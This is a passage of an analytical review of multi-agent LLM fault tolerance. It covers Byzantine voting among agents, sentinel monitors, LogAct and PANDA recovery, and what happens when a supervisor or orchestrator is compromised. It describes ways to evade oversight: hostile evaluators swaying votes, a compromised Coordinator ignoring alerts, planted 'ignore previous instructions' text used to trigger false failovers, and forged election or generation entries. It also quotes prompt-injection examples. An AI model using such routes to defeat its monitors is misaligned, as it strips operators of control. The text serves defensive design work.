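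In DecentLLMs, a group of worker agents answers the question in parallel. A separate group of evaluator agents scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as whether it contradicts known facts or ignores the instructions. The system combines the evaluators' scores for each answer by taking their geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This median stays near most of the scores even when a few extreme ones would distort an average. The system then selects the answer with the highest combined score.

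On 100 questions from a hard multiple-choice benchmark, DecentLLMs got 71 right, against 64 for voting with a two-thirds quorum and 50 for a simple majority. The comparison is not entirely fair to the two voting methods, because Jo and Park assumed that the leader always had an answer just good enough to pass the vote instead of running the methods with real leaders. Some leaders would do better.

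The latency result has a similar weakness. DecentLLMs took about 221 seconds to reach a decision however many agents were malicious, while the time for the leader-based designs rose almost linearly with the number of malicious agents. The test assumed the worst case, in which malicious leaders came up one after another. The result supports the claim that bad leaders can delay decisions, but it doesn't show how often that would happen.

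Jo and Park also tested hostile evaluators, on a single question. They started with eight honest evaluators and added hostile ones, up to seven in total, that gave full marks to a malicious worker and zero to everyone else. An honest worker's answer won until they added the seventh hostile evaluator, when the malicious answer won even though most evaluators were still honest. The malicious answers were easy to spot because they contained advertisements and altered numbers. A subtle backdoor in a patch would presumably score much better.

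The design tolerates nearly half of each group being malicious, compared with less than a third in PBFT. In exchange, it assumes that every message arrives within a known time, which Castro and Liskov considered dangerous under attack. It also chooses among finished answers, whereas an orchestrator has to keep track of a task for hours and give instructions along the way, so a company that wants an orchestrator can't simply do without a leader.

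### When the faulty agents are merely weak

*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that groups of seven LLM agents can reach correct answers even when six are Byzantine, far beyond the classical limit of two.

The "malicious" agents ran GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model than the honest agent's GPT-4o-mini. The basic instructions told both to be helpful, so the "malicious" agents were not attackers. Zheng and colleagues chose the ten questions in each test because strong models tended to get them right and weak ones wrong. Even so, when all seven agents could communicate with one another, 63% of their first answers to the maths questions were correct. The six "malicious" agents must therefore have been right about 57% of the time, even if the honest agent was always right.

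Zheng and colleagues then built CP-WBFT, a voting method that gives more weight to confident agents. An agent adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident, and the group picks the answer with the highest average confidence. One version, which relies on each model's stated confidence, worked well for maths but poorly for questions about whether a request was safe to answer. In a star-shaped network with a weak agent at the centre, accuracy on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%.

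The other version gets its confidence reading from the model's internal activity instead of asking the model. A small classifier, trained on right and wrong answers, uses that activity to estimate whether the current answer is right. With one Llama 3.1 model and six older Llama 3 models, the final vote was correct on all ten questions in every network tested. This is an interesting result about finding the one competent member of a group, but the classical limit applies to machines that may do anything, including forging the confidence reading. None of these models behaved that way, so the experiment provides evidence about errors but very little about hostile control.

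*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested the version in which agents report their confidence. A hostile agent repeated wrong answers from a weak model and always claimed complete confidence. In a fully connected group of seven, with one such agent and two weak but honest ones, the hostile agent persuaded strong agents to abandon correct answers, and the strong agents' accuracy on a set of maths problems fell from 81% to 50%. On common-sense questions, where the strong agents ran GPT-5, it fell from 85% to 17%.

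Lee and colleagues propose Self-Anchored Consensus, in which each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers and its own. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own, and then revises its answer using the rest. The agents repeat this for six rounds. With the same mix of agents, the strong agents' accuracy fell from 81% to 78% on the maths problems and from 83% to 82% on the common-sense ones.

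The network also needs enough connections. Lee and colleagues require that for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group has a member with F + 1 or more neighbours outside it. That agent still receives an outside answer after discarding F answers, so the network can't split into isolated groups. With F set to 3, a group of seven meets this condition, even though PBFT could tolerate only two faulty replicas among seven. The two results are compatible because PBFT guarantees that honest machines agree even when nothing in a message reveals whether it is true. Lee and colleagues use questions with checkable answers and prove only that useful information keeps circulating. They acknowledge that an agent that scores answers badly may discard the right one and keep the wrong one.

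In the paper's hardest test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, faced three hostile ones on competition maths. Under CP-WBFT, a majority of the honest agents ended up with the right answer on 10% of the problems, compared with 93% under Self-Anchored Consensus. But each honest agent had answered every problem correctly before the discussion began. Because they made up four of the seven agents, a plain majority vote on first answers would have been right every time, slightly better than the result under Self-Anchored Consensus.

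The method is also expensive. A group of n agents that runs for T rounds makes n(1 + 2T) model calls, so seven agents running for six rounds make 91 calls to answer one question. If the software company used the method to approve 50 tool calls in a release, it would pay for 4,550 model calls.

Lee and colleagues tested only one kind of attack, using single questions and agents without tools. Jo and Park also scripted their attackers. Neither team had the group remove a hostile supervisor during a task and transfer its authority to another, so the best evidence for that step is still PBFT's proof, which was written for servers.

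### Do the bounds apply to agents?

One objection to voting among LLM supervisors is that uncompromised models can disagree. PBFT requires replicas to be deterministic, so the same request in the same state always gives the same result. Two copies of an LLM supervisor may reach different verdicts on the same patch, and nobody can tell from the votes whether one is compromised.

Castro and Liskov faced a small version of this problem with file timestamps, because every machine's clock is slightly different. They had the leader propose a single timestamp for all the replicas to record. When a single proposal isn't good enough, the leader collects values from 2f + 1 replicas, and every replica applies the same formula to them, such as taking the median. Supervisors could do this with risk scores. If two honest supervisors score a patch at 20 and 30 out of 100 and a hostile one scores it at 100,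 the median is 30. One hostile supervisor among three can't push the median outside the range of the honest scores.

This gets the supervisors to agree on a decision, but the decision can still be wrong. Suppose one of four supervisors is compromised, a release needs three approvals, and each honest supervisor misjudges a patch 10% of the time, independently of the others. The compromised supervisor votes against every good patch and for every bad one. A good patch then needs approval from all three honest supervisors, which happens about 73% of the time (0.9³), so about 27% of good patches get stuck. A bad patch passes if at least two of the three honest supervisors make a mistake, which happens 2.8% of the time. That is much lower than the 10% risk with a single honest supervisor, but it comes with much more delay.

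A more serious objection is that the 2.8% depends on the errors being independent. If the three honest supervisors run the same model and always make the same mistakes, bad patches pass 10% of the time and the extra supervisors add nothing. In 2002, Castro and Liskov saw little benefit in any form of replication when failures are strongly correlated. In 1999, they had advised giving each machine different software, a different administrator and a different root password. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (2020), a blog review of the protocol, adds that even separately written programs may fail together, because developers tend to make similar mistakes.

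LLM supervisors are more vulnerable than servers in this respect. An attacker has to break into three machines to control three well-separated servers, but may need only one paragraph in a bug report to mislead three supervisors that all read it. Different models often make the same mistakes, so giving the supervisors different information may help more than using different models. For example, one supervisor could see only the code and the test results, and never the bug report. The company could also include a supervisor that isn't a language model. Voting does work well against mistakes that vary randomly between runs, which language models make often.

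In *LogAct*, Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues (2026) reject this approach for agents. Their system records every action in a shared log before an agent carries it out. They argue that nobody can reasonably assume a limit on how many agents will misbehave, and that running 3f + 1 copies of an agent would cost too much. They also point out that replication assumes each copy has its own state. Four replicas of a file server can each write to their own disk, but four copies of the release worker would all deploy to the same live servers.

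Replicating the supervisor but not the workers would answer much of this objection. One worker would prepare the release, four supervisors would vote on it, and the deployment would happen once. To limit the cost, the company could require a vote only for irreversible actions.

Three supervisors might also be enough. Bessani, Lung and Verissimo present algorithms that need only 2f + 1 replicas, provided that each can use a small trusted service that is simple enough for engineers to verify. Three supervisors were too few in the example with A, B and C because C could tell A one thing and B another. The service prevents this by stopping a machine from sending different versions of the same message to different parties. The arrangement therefore depends on nobody breaking the trusted service.

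The argument about the limit is harder to answer because the company can choose f = 1 but can't know that only one supervisor will ever be compromised, especially if they all read text from strangers. Proactive recovery and different sources of information make that assumption more plausible but don't prove it.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also make assumptions of this kind. They prefer to have trusted verifiers check an untrusted agent through a trusted log. They expect the part that executes actions to misbehave, so they isolate the parts that approve them. But their recovery procedures assume that the approving parts fail by crashing. If an attacker took over the verifiers, the log would show only properly approved actions.

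## Sentinel Agents and DRAMA: noticing that a controller has been compromised

PBFT replaces a leader that stalls, but a compromised orchestrator can work at full speed. If it instructs the release worker to deploy a bad version, no timer expires and no heartbeat stops, so detecting the problem requires examining the orchestrator's instructions.

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gosmar and Dahl, 2025) proposes using separate AI agents to monitor the others. The agents talk in a shared channel, and sentinel agents read it for planted instructions, leaks of private data, false claims and signs of collusion. A single Coordinator Agent writes the rules that the sentinels apply and decides which agents may take part. Gosmar and Dahl prefer dedicated sentinels to checks inside every worker because a worker sees only its own part of the conversation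 and could hardly notice two others colluding.

What a sentinel can do depends on where it runs:

- A sidecar runs next to one agent. It reads what that agent sends and receives, and it can alter or block a message.
- A proxy stands between the agents and the channel, so every message passes through it. It can also block messages, but if it breaks down, nobody can communicate.
- A listener reads the whole channel but can't block anything. A harmful message reaches the other agents before the alert does.

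When a sentinel finds a problem, it alerts the Coordinator, which can change the rules, warn the other agents or quarantine the sender. In a log from the prototype, three agents were planning a two-day trip to New York when the vendor agent told the others to ignore their previous instructions and book a nonrefundable flight. A listener alerted the Coordinator, which quarantined the vendor and dropped its later messages. The vendor posted two more messages in the 14 seconds between the bad message and the quarantine, which is long enough for a release worker to deploy a bad version.

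Dropping an agent's messages is a form of fencing, but it blocks only the message channel. A quarantined agent with its own password for the deployment server could still log in until someone revoked the password.

### What the prototype caught

In their first test, Gosmar and Dahl sent the prototype 162 attacks, and it detected all of them. The test included no harmless messages, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored just as well. A later version of the paper reports a much better test, with 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages, all synthetic. They deliberately made the harmless messages difficult, for example by having some quote an attack in order to discuss it.

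The main detectors were four text patterns and a small language model that scored each message for risk. Gosmar and Dahl tried two models, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3 8B.

| What raises the alarm | Attacks caught, of 500 | False alarms, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Text patterns | 130 | 50 |
| Gemma | 419 | 57 |
| Qwen3 | 217 | 11 |
| Text patterns or Gemma | 419 | 84 |
| Text patterns and Gemma together | 130 | 23 |

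Gemma caught all 180 of the easy attacks but only 93 of the 135 hard ones. The text patterns caught none of the medium or hard attacks. Adding the patterns to Gemma produced 27 more false alarms and no additional detections.

Qwen3 scored low mostly because of where Gosmar and Dahl had set the threshold. When they chose a new threshold using half of the messages and applied it to the other half, Qwen3's detection rate on that second half rose from 40% to 69%, while false alarms rose from 1.6% to 4.1%. A company that changes the model in its sentinel would therefore have to set the threshold again.

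Gemma took about 9.5 seconds per message on a laptop, which is acceptable for a listener but too slow for a sidecar that holds each message until the check finishes.

Gosmar and Dahl also tested a simple behavioural check on 100 longer conversations. The check looks for bursts of messages and repeated phrases. It caught 40 of the 50 hostile conversations, but it also flagged all 25 harmless ones in which someone had a legitimate reason to repeat a question. LLM agents often repeat a step that failed, so this check might flag ordinary retries as attacks.

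These results concern hostile messages, so they are more relevant to compromise than most research on agent recovery. But a compromised orchestrator doesn't have to write anything that looks like an attack. "Deploy version 2.4" reads the same whether version 2.4 is sound or contains a backdoor. Gosmar and Dahl did not test collusion between agents, and the second test used only small models, with about 8 and 12 billion parameters. They switched quarantine off for the first test, and the second only scored messages, so neither measured how well the Coordinator removes an agent.

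### When the Coordinator is the compromised part

The Coordinator writes the rules, receives the alerts and orders the quarantines, so an attacker who controls it can weaken the rules, ignore the alerts and quarantine any honest agent that objects. Gosmar and Dahl allow for a sidecar sentinel next to the Coordinator, and it might well detect a suspicious order, but it would apply the Coordinator's rules and send its alerts to the Coordinator.

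The prototype's sentinel also publishes its alerts in the channel and on a live feed, and it logs every message and alert. A person reading these could see that the Coordinator was ignoring alerts, but would have to remove it by some other means, because Gosmar and Dahl describe no standby for the Coordinator and no agent with the authority to replace it.

In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, Gosmar, Coin and colleagues (2026) propose a common format for reporting the condition of agents, a draft they have not yet tested. Each agent sends heartbeats to a central server, which marks the agent as unreachable after 2.5 missed intervals, or 25 seconds if heartbeats are ten seconds apart. The heartbeat can also carry a counter that rises with each completed step, so the server can detect an agent that is running but stuck. This check is similar to, but simpler than, the semantic health check in LogAct,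 which examines what an agent has been doing.

Gosmar and colleagues acknowledge that none of this reveals a compromised agent that sends false reports. As a partial remedy, they display other components' observations next to the agent's own report. If an orchestrator reports that it is healthy while three workers report that it has stopped answering them, an engineer can see the contradiction.

The draft also ranks authority, with operators at the top, sentinels next, and an agent reporting on itself last. A component can clear a warning flag only if it ranks at least as high as whoever set it. This works well against a compromised worker, which can't release itself from quarantine.

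Flagging works badly against a compromised Coordinator, which has the same operator rank as a human. The Coordinator could clear any flag that a sentinel put on an agent colluding with it and, as the draft is written, flags set by people too. The draft does bar a monitored agent from clearing its own flags, but the server would have to enforce that rule even when the Coordinator presented its operator credential. Ranking people above the Coordinator would fix much of this, as long as a person was monitoring the system.

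### DRAMA: agents that guard one another

The workers can also guard one another. *DRAMA* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) implements such a system for agents that find and handle objects in a simulated home.

A scheduling layer scores every agent for every task. An agent scores higher if it has spare capacity and is close to where the task probably is. The scheduler assigns tasks to maximize the total score, with at most two tasks per agent. For each task, it also ranks the other agents as backups. Zhao and colleagues call this ranking a trust chain, but the score does not measure trustworthiness.

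Each agent has a guard module that monitors its peers' heartbeat and status. If the agent doing a task fails, responsibility passes immediately to the next agent in the chain. A takeover module reassigns the unfinished work, taking into account how busy and how close the remaining agents are.

Zhao and colleagues tested DRAMA with up to five agents. They removed one or two partway through a task, added new ones, brought a removed agent back, or replaced it with a new agent in a different place. Of the six systems, only DRAMA could finish the work after agents dropped out, because the other five had no way to hand over an unfinished task.

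In the speed comparison, the other systems received extra information about the goal and the progress so far. When a group of four lost one agent, DRAMA needed 57.2 steps on average, and the best of the others needed 59.3. Without the trust chain, DRAMA needed 60.9. Its agents also got in each other's way more often without the chain, performing the same action on the same object in 4.4% of steps instead of 2.6%.

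DRAMA's experiments are decent evidence about agents that disappear, but none involved a hostile agent, and the design seems poorly suited to one. A compromised agent that kept sending heartbeats would keep its task. A compromised guardian could falsely report that a healthy agent had failed and take over its work. In PBFT, one replica can't do this because f + 1 replicas have to request a change of leader, but DRAMA has no such vote. If agents report their own availability, a compromised one could also claim to be idle and move up the chain.

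### Faults that survive a retry

Reassigning a task helps if the problem was the agent that had it, but not if the problem is in the information that comes with the task, because the next agent receives the same information. The experiments in *OrchestraBench* show how much this distinction matters.

In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through a chain of calculations, each of which used the result of the one before. The researchers introduced five kinds of fault, with 30 runs for each:

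- When a tool failed, the model did the calculation by hand and always reached the right final answer.
- When an instruction was ambiguous, it reached the right answer in 30% of runs.
- When the context contained false information, when two sub-agents gave conflicting results, or when the model acted too early, it never reached the right answer.

A failed tool returns an error message, but false information in the context looks like any other input, so the model calculates correctly from a wrong number. Retrying didn't help because the wrong number was still in the context. The model repeated the mistake, and the retries only made it take longer to notice.

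The researchers also presented the same calculations as a loan application passing through four departments. The model still never recovered from the last three faults, and its recovery rate from tool failures fell to 70% of runs. Two other Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5, did about as badly on those three faults, although Opus resolved 10% of the conflicting results. Newer models may do better.

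In another experiment, which is more useful for designing a supervisor, the model could repair the damage from hidden faults but rarely noticed it unaided. When the researchers let the model make corrections and gave it the correct earlier value, it recovered from 67% of the faults. When they let it make corrections without that value, it recovered from 8%, about the same as with no special help.

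A supervisor checking an orchestrator would likewise benefit from a reference that the orchestrator can't edit. At the software company, this could be the original task and a fingerprint of the code that the reviewers approved. If the orchestrator orders any other code to be deployed, the supervisor can easily detect the mismatch. Switching to a standby orchestrator that reads the same corrupted notes would be little better than a retry.

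These experiments cover errors, not hostile control. One model played every role, and the researchers wrote the faults into its prompts. An attacker would presumably choose false information that is harder to spot.

### How many takeovers would be justified?

Suppose the company now has an hourly check for a compromised supervisor, and an alarm triggers failover automatically. For illustration, assume that an attacker controls the supervisor in 1 of every 10,000 hours, and that the check detects compromise 95% of the time and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours.

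In 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months, the check raises 0.95 correct alarms on average. It also raises 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 false ones. The share of takeovers that are justified is

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 100) ≈ 0.9%.

So about 99 of every 100 takeovers replace a healthy supervisor. The company would have a takeover roughly every four days, and each would interrupt the supervisor's work.

If the company requires two independent checks to agree, the false alarms drop to 9,999 × 0.01² ≈ 1. The chance of detecting a real compromise drops too, to 0.95² ≈ 90%. The share of justified takeovers is now

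0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 1) ≈ 47%.

The second check is usually worth adding. It prevents about 99 needless takeovers but misses an extra 0.0475 compromises, so a single check would be better only if missing a compromise did more than about 2,000 times as much harm as a needless takeover. That might be true for a company that sends software to millions of customers.

The 47% also depends on the two checks being independent, and the Sentinel test gives reason to doubt that they would be. If the false alarms from the text patterns and from Gemma had been unrelated, both would have flagged about 6 of the 500 harmless messages. Both flagged 23, nearly half of the 50 that the patterns flagged. If the company's second check confirmed false alarms at that rate, the company would see 46 needless takeovers in 10,000 hours, and only about 2% of all takeovers would be justified. Ordinary messages might produce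 less overlap, since Gosmar and Dahl put attack phrases into their harmless ones. But two language models may also share blind spots, which would lower the detection rate for both at once.

Running the same check twice may add nothing. Gosmar and Dahl ran Gemma twice on all 1,000 messages, using settings that minimise randomness, and got identical risk scores. A useful second check would need different evidence, such as the deployment server's record of what the supervisor had approved.

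### Takeovers that an attacker provokes

So far the false alarms have been accidents. An attacker who can cause them deliberately gains some control over who is in charge.

Suppose an attacker has compromised the company's standby supervisor but not the primary. The attacker files a bug report containing the words "ignore previous instructions". The primary correctly blocks the patch and quotes those words in its explanation. A sentinel using the four text patterns in Gosmar and Dahl's prototype would then flag the primary, because one of them matches this kind of phrase. Another matches any message containing "password" or "token", including a report that the password tests passed. If one alert is enough to trigger failover, the company replaces the uncompromised primary with the compromised standby. The attacker then stops provoking alarms, and the standby stays in charge.

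An attacker might also succeed by disabling a sentinel. Gosmar and colleagues recommend that the Coordinator treat a sentinel's silence as a security event, for example by reducing the permissions of the agents that sentinel was watching. This is a sensible precaution, but it lets an attacker who can overload a sentinel restrict a whole group of honest agents.

A peer's complaint about an agent appears next to that agent's own health report but doesn't replace it, so a single lying agent can't get an honest one marked as unhealthy. The design leaves open whether several agreeing peers should be able to do so, and how many it should take.

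The company can reduce the danger by investigating an alarm before it transfers authority. In the sequence Gosmar and colleagues describe, a sentinel first puts the suspect agent under review, and the Coordinator looks for other evidence before it quarantines or clears the agent. During the review, the company could pause deployments without letting the standby approve them. It could also run the same checks on the standby as on the primary before handing over control. With the illustrative numbers above, a single check would then cause a short pause every four days instead of a change of supervisor.

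An attacker could still use false alarms to delay releases. Replacing supervisors on a schedule, as Castro and Liskov do with servers, would avoid this because no alarm would trigger a replacement and an attacker couldn't bring one forward. But a compromised supervisor would keep its authority until its scheduled replacement.

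## LogAct and PANDA: a standby agent that resumes from the record

A new component has to find out what the old one was doing, whatever triggered the replacement. Two systems from 2026 help a standby agent do this. LogAct keeps a log of everything an agent does, and PANDA lets agents save their progress with one another. Both are designed for crashes and ordinary errors.

### An agent in four parts

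In LogAct, which Balakrishnan and colleagues at Meta described in April 2026, an agent consists of four programs that communicate through an append-only log. They can add entries to the log but can't change or delete old ones. If the software company built its release worker this way, deploying version 2.4 would go as follows:

1. The Driver sends the task to a language model, which proposes an action, such as running the deployment script. The Driver writes the action in the log as an intention.
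2. The Voters read the intention, and each adds a vote. A Voter can be a set of fixed rules or another language model.
3. The Decider applies the current voting policy and writes either a commit or an abort.
4. The Executor runs the action if it finds a commit, then writes the result. The Driver reads the result, and the cycle starts again.

Each program can write only certain types of log entry. The Executor can write results but not votes or commits, so it can't approve its own actions. It is the part most exposed to attack because it runs code that a language model wrote, so the design keeps it on separate infrastructure from the Voters and the Decider. A hijacked Executor could still report false results, but the log would show which actions the Voters had approved, and an engineer could compare them with what is on the servers. The separation was less complete in the experiments, where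 the Driver ran alongside the Executor.

The log is useful to a standby because every action appears in it before it happens. The agent also handles one intention at a time, so after a crash at most one action has an unknown outcome. If the worker deploys version 2.4 and crashes before recording the result, the standby finds a committed intention with no result and can check the deployment server for that version. The log takes little storage. A 30-second task produced about 80 KB, of which 70 KB was the agent's standard instructions.

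### Fencing the old Driver

The Driver's state is its conversation history. A new Driver loads the latest saved copy and replays the log entries written since. The log includes the model's answers, so the new Driver can reconstruct the conversation exactly. If it had to query the model again, it might get different answers.

Two Drivers must not work at the same time, because each would respond to the same result with its own intention. A new Driver therefore begins by writing an entry that elects itself, and the old Driver shuts down when it reads that entry. But the old Driver may already be writing another intention. In Balakrishnan and colleagues' example, Driver B elects itself just as Driver A writes an intention. B's election gets slot 9 in the log and A's intention gets slot 10. A had not yet read B's entry, but every program reading the log must still ignore A's intention because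 it comes after the election.

If the two entries had been logged in the opposite order, A's intention would have been valid, and B would have had to deal with its result. Because the log order determines whether A's intention is valid, there is no need to compare clocks or wait for A to stand down.

This fencing covers only commands that go through the log. Driver A might still send a stale command directly to the deployment server, just as a quarantined agent could if it kept its password. A broadly similar stale command contributed to Amazon's cloud outage in October 2025.

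A hostile Driver could also exploit the election rule, because each Driver writes its own election entry. A compromised Driver A could read B's election in slot 9 and elect itself again in slot 11, and the other programs would then reject B's commands. To prevent this, the company would have to withdraw A's permission to write to the log before starting B. LogAct's access controls should make that possible, but the paper doesn't cover this case. Its recovery analysis assumes that every part except the Executor fails only by crashing.

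The other parts need different treatment:

| Part | If two run at once | How a replacement takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | They may issue conflicting intentions | It elects itself in the log |
| Voter | No conflict, because the policy asks for a type of Voter, not a particular one | It loads its saved state, reads the log and starts voting |
| Decider | They write the same decision twice, and the Executor ignores the duplicate | It loads its saved state and continues reading the log |
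| Executor | An action may run twice | It records its restart and waits for new instructions |

A new Voter can start voting without an election, which is convenient after a crash, but an attacker with a Voter's credentials could also start voting alongside the honest Voter.

The Executor is the hardest part to replace because its actions change things outside the log. When the Executor restarts, the Driver prompts the model for commands to check what happened. These commands go through the Voters like any others, so the Executor can't use recovery to avoid approval. Someone must also cut the old Executor off from outside services unless every action is safe to repeat.

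### Taking over from a slow worker

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested recovery on a simple job in which an orchestrator asked a worker to compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of the contents, for each of 2,000 folders. This normally took one to two minutes. On the eighth run, the worker exceeded a three-minute limit with 1,184 folders finished, and the researchers replaced it with a recovery agent.

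The recovery agent had instructions to read the old worker's intentions, redo the last one without repeating finished work, and fix anything that was obviously slow. It counted the finished lines in the output file and examined the old code, which listed and sorted every file in the directory tree, a very slow process on a network drive. The agent wrote a faster version and tested it on one folder. These steps took 31 seconds, and the agent then processed the remaining 816 folders in 0.36 seconds.

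Balakrishnan and colleagues call this semantic recovery, because the agent works out what is left to do from the meaning of the log and the state of the files. This is an advantage over restarting from a saved state, which would have run the same slow code again. However, this was a single run, and the agent's last logged check was a line count, which wouldn't reveal a wrong checksum.

LogAct is also meant to support a semantic health check, in which a standby reads the primary's log and judges whether the primary needs replacing. This would be useful against a compromised orchestrator that still sends heartbeats. In this test, though, a time limit triggered the replacement and the recovery agent diagnosed the problem only afterwards, so the test doesn't show whether a standby can tell from the log when to take over.

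The replaced worker was slow, not hostile, and the policy during recovery committed every action without a vote. A compromised worker could have left a code comment saying the remaining folders also had to be uploaded to an outside server. If the recovery agent had believed the comment, nothing in this setup would have stopped the upload. A company that suspects an attack would want its Voters working during recovery, when the recovery agent is reading material the attacker may have written.

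### What the Voters stop

The Voters had a separate test on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which text planted in an agent's environment tries to make it do something the user didn't ask for. Balakrishnan and colleagues used a model from 2024 that was vulnerable to these attacks and compared it with a newer one:

| Setup | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
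| 2024 model, no Voters | 48.2% | 81.4% | 6.7 s |
| With a rule-based Voter | 1.4% | 49.5% | 10.6 s |
| With rule-based and LLM Voters | 1.4% | 78.4% | 12.2 s |
| Newer model, no Voters | 0% | 91.8% | 13.3 s |

The rules blocked nearly every attack but also many legitimate actions. The LLM Voter recovered most of the lost work by overruling the rules when they seemed mistaken. The remaining 1.4% of attacks needed only a written answer, so a Voter had no action to block.

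This is evidence about hostile input, but it probably overstates how well the rules work. An LLM wrote the rules after examining the same model's runs on the benchmark, so they may do worse against unfamiliar attacks. The newer model needed no Voters here, but it came out after AgentDojo and may have been trained on it.

The voting policy also has a weakness, because an action goes ahead if either Voter approves it. An attacker who can fool the LLM Voter therefore doesn't need to get past the rules. The LLM Voter also reads the results of earlier actions, which may contain text the attacker planted. None of the attacks in this test exploited this weakness, but they weren't written to target the LLM Voter.

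In another run, the researchers added the rule-based Voter after 312 seconds and the LLM Voter after 655, without stopping the agent, by writing new policy entries in the log. Only privileged administrators may write these entries. An administrator could presumably remove a compromised Voter in the same way, so LogAct offers a practical way to replace a supervisor in the middle of a task, but anyone who holds the administrator's credentials controls the replacement.

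### How PANDA replaces agents

LogAct's recovery test involved one worker, whereas *PANDA* (Laws and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) deals with large groups of agents that belong to different owners and form a small team for each task. A team can be a star, with an orchestrator at the centre, a chain, in which each agent passes the work to the next, or a mesh, in which the agents agree on a plan by voting.

Each agent regularly pings another by sending it a short message and waiting for a reply. If none arrives, it asks several other agents to try. If they get no reply either, the group declares the silent agent dead after a timeout and tells everyone. These extra pings help distinguish a dead agent from a single bad connection.

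Laws and Nita-Rotaru give the expected detection time as

T × e ÷ (e − 1) ≈ 1.58T,

where T is the time between pings. If every agent in a large group picks its target at random, the chance that nobody picks the dead agent in a given round is about 1/e, or 37%. Someone therefore notices with a probability of 63% per round, which takes 1 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 1.58 rounds on average. With a ping every ten seconds, that is about 16 seconds.

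The group can mistakenly remove an agent that is still alive. If that agent learns of its removal, it announces itself again, which cancels the removal. This makes sense when the group only needs to know whether the agent is alive, but fencing requires the opposite, and a compromised agent would be able to rejoin the same way.

To replace a team member, PANDA first looks for a teammate with the same skill, then for a suitable agent that the team already knows about, and finally broadcasts a request. In the chain, each agent keeps a copy of the work it passed on until the next agent confirms that it has finished its part and handed over the result. If the next agent dies before confirming this, the agent holding the copy sends it to a replacement.

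But the failed agent may have passed the task on just before it failed, in which case two versions are now running. PANDA gives the reissued version a higher generation number, and agents further down the chain drop any version with a lower one. This works like the slot order in LogAct and has the same weakness against an attacker, because an agent could stop the legitimate version by falsely issuing a higher number.

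### Crashes and a faulty agent

Laws and Nita-Rotaru tested PANDA on questions that require combining information from two Wikipedia pages. Ten worker agents ran GPT-5.4-mini, and at least one agent crashed during every task. All three PANDA layouts completed 100% of the tasks, while the three comparison systems, Magentic-One, AgentNet and Internet of Agents, completed none.

The 0% is weak evidence of how often those systems would fail in normal use, because they couldn't replace a crashed agent and the test guaranteed a crash. "Completed" also only means that the system gave an answer, right or wrong. Accuracy is a more informative measure, and PANDA's fell only moderately. Measured by word overlap with the correct answer, it went from 74% in a test without crashes to 72% for the star layout, from 76% to 68% for the chain, and from 79% to 72% for the mesh. These figures come from the version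 in which every agent could search all of Wikipedia.

In the other main test, one agent was faulty from the start and always returned an unrelated search result. With full access to Wikipedia, PANDA's star layout got 64% of answers exactly right, compared with 66.5% without faults. Magentic-One, which can't replace a faulty agent, got 45%. Internet of Agents got 24.5% and AgentNet got 1%, even though both could have found healthy replacements.

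This shows that an orchestrator can notice useless answers, which a ping can't detect, and replace the agent that gives them. It doesn't test hostile control, because an attacker would return a false answer about the right subject, which is harder to recognise than a search result about the wrong one.

### If the orchestrator itself fails

In both tests, a healthy orchestrator could replace a failed worker. Replacing the orchestrator is harder, and an appendix to PANDA describes how to do it. As the orchestrator works, it sends one or more peers a checkpoint containing the plan, the finished subtasks, their results and the subtasks in progress. If the orchestrator crashes, a peer with the checkpoint finds a replacement and resumes the task from that point.

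None of the experiments isolates this takeover. Laws and Nita-Rotaru also checked a formal model of PANDA's failure detection, team assembly and swaps. They verified that every completed task had agents with the required skills, that no agent believed it belonged to a team it hadn't joined, and that every task eventually finishes or fails. None of these properties covers whether a new orchestrator resumes from a correct checkpoint.

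The design looks sound for recovering from a crash. The list of subtasks in progress is especially useful because the new orchestrator needs to check those subtasks before repeating anything. The design offers little protection against a compromised orchestrator, since the orchestrator writes its own checkpoint. Unlike a PBFT checkpoint, this checkpoint needs no signatures from others, so a hostile orchestrator could list a malicious patch as finished and tested, and its replacement would continue from there. The peer that holds the checkpoint could also falsely report a crash and start an orchestrator of its choice.

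Other research on recovery often assumes that the orchestrator survives. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* reports that diagnosing a fault before choosing a remedy raised task success to 98.8%, compared with 94.5% for simply retrying. With only one recovery attempt allowed, the figures were 94.0% and 85.3%. But the orchestrator carries out the repairs, and nothing replaces it if it fails.

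### Keeping the agents running

Commercial guidance focuses more on replacing the control plane that coordinates the agents. Amazon Web Services' *Multi-agent orchestration* recommends a redundant control plane and a ranked list of substitutes for each critical agent. It also recommends health checks that start a substitute without waiting for a timeout, and regular exercises in which engineers deliberately cause failures. It warns that many teams never test their substitutes, so they discover the gaps during a real incident.

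This is good advice for keeping the service available, but it doesn't address a control plane that runs normally under an attacker's control. A redundant copy with the same rules and saved state would probably continue the attack.

Some of the advice could make a compromise worse. AWS's *AGENTREL04-BP04 Implement resilient control planes for agent coordination* recommends designing agents to finish work in progress during a brief control-plane outage. If the company's orchestrator has crashed, this saves a good release. But if an engineer has just shut the orchestrator down because an attacker controls it, the work in progress may be a malicious release, and the workers should stop immediately. The signal that the orchestrator is gone should therefore include the reason, and it needs to come from a source other than the orchestrator.

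For security incidents, separate guidance from AWS recommends procedures for shutting down high-risk systems, and safe fallback systems and staff to keep essential operations running while the agents are offline. At the software company, that could mean having two engineers who can still release an urgent patch by hand.

### When the standby inherits the problem

Suppose a bug report misled the company's orchestrator at 10:00, and someone noticed at 14:00. The log accurately records the bug report, the orchestrator's reasoning about it, and four hours of apparently successful work based on that reasoning. A standby that reads the whole log receives the same misleading text along with many reasons to believe it. With contaminated state like this, a more complete handover makes the standby more likely to repeat the mistake.

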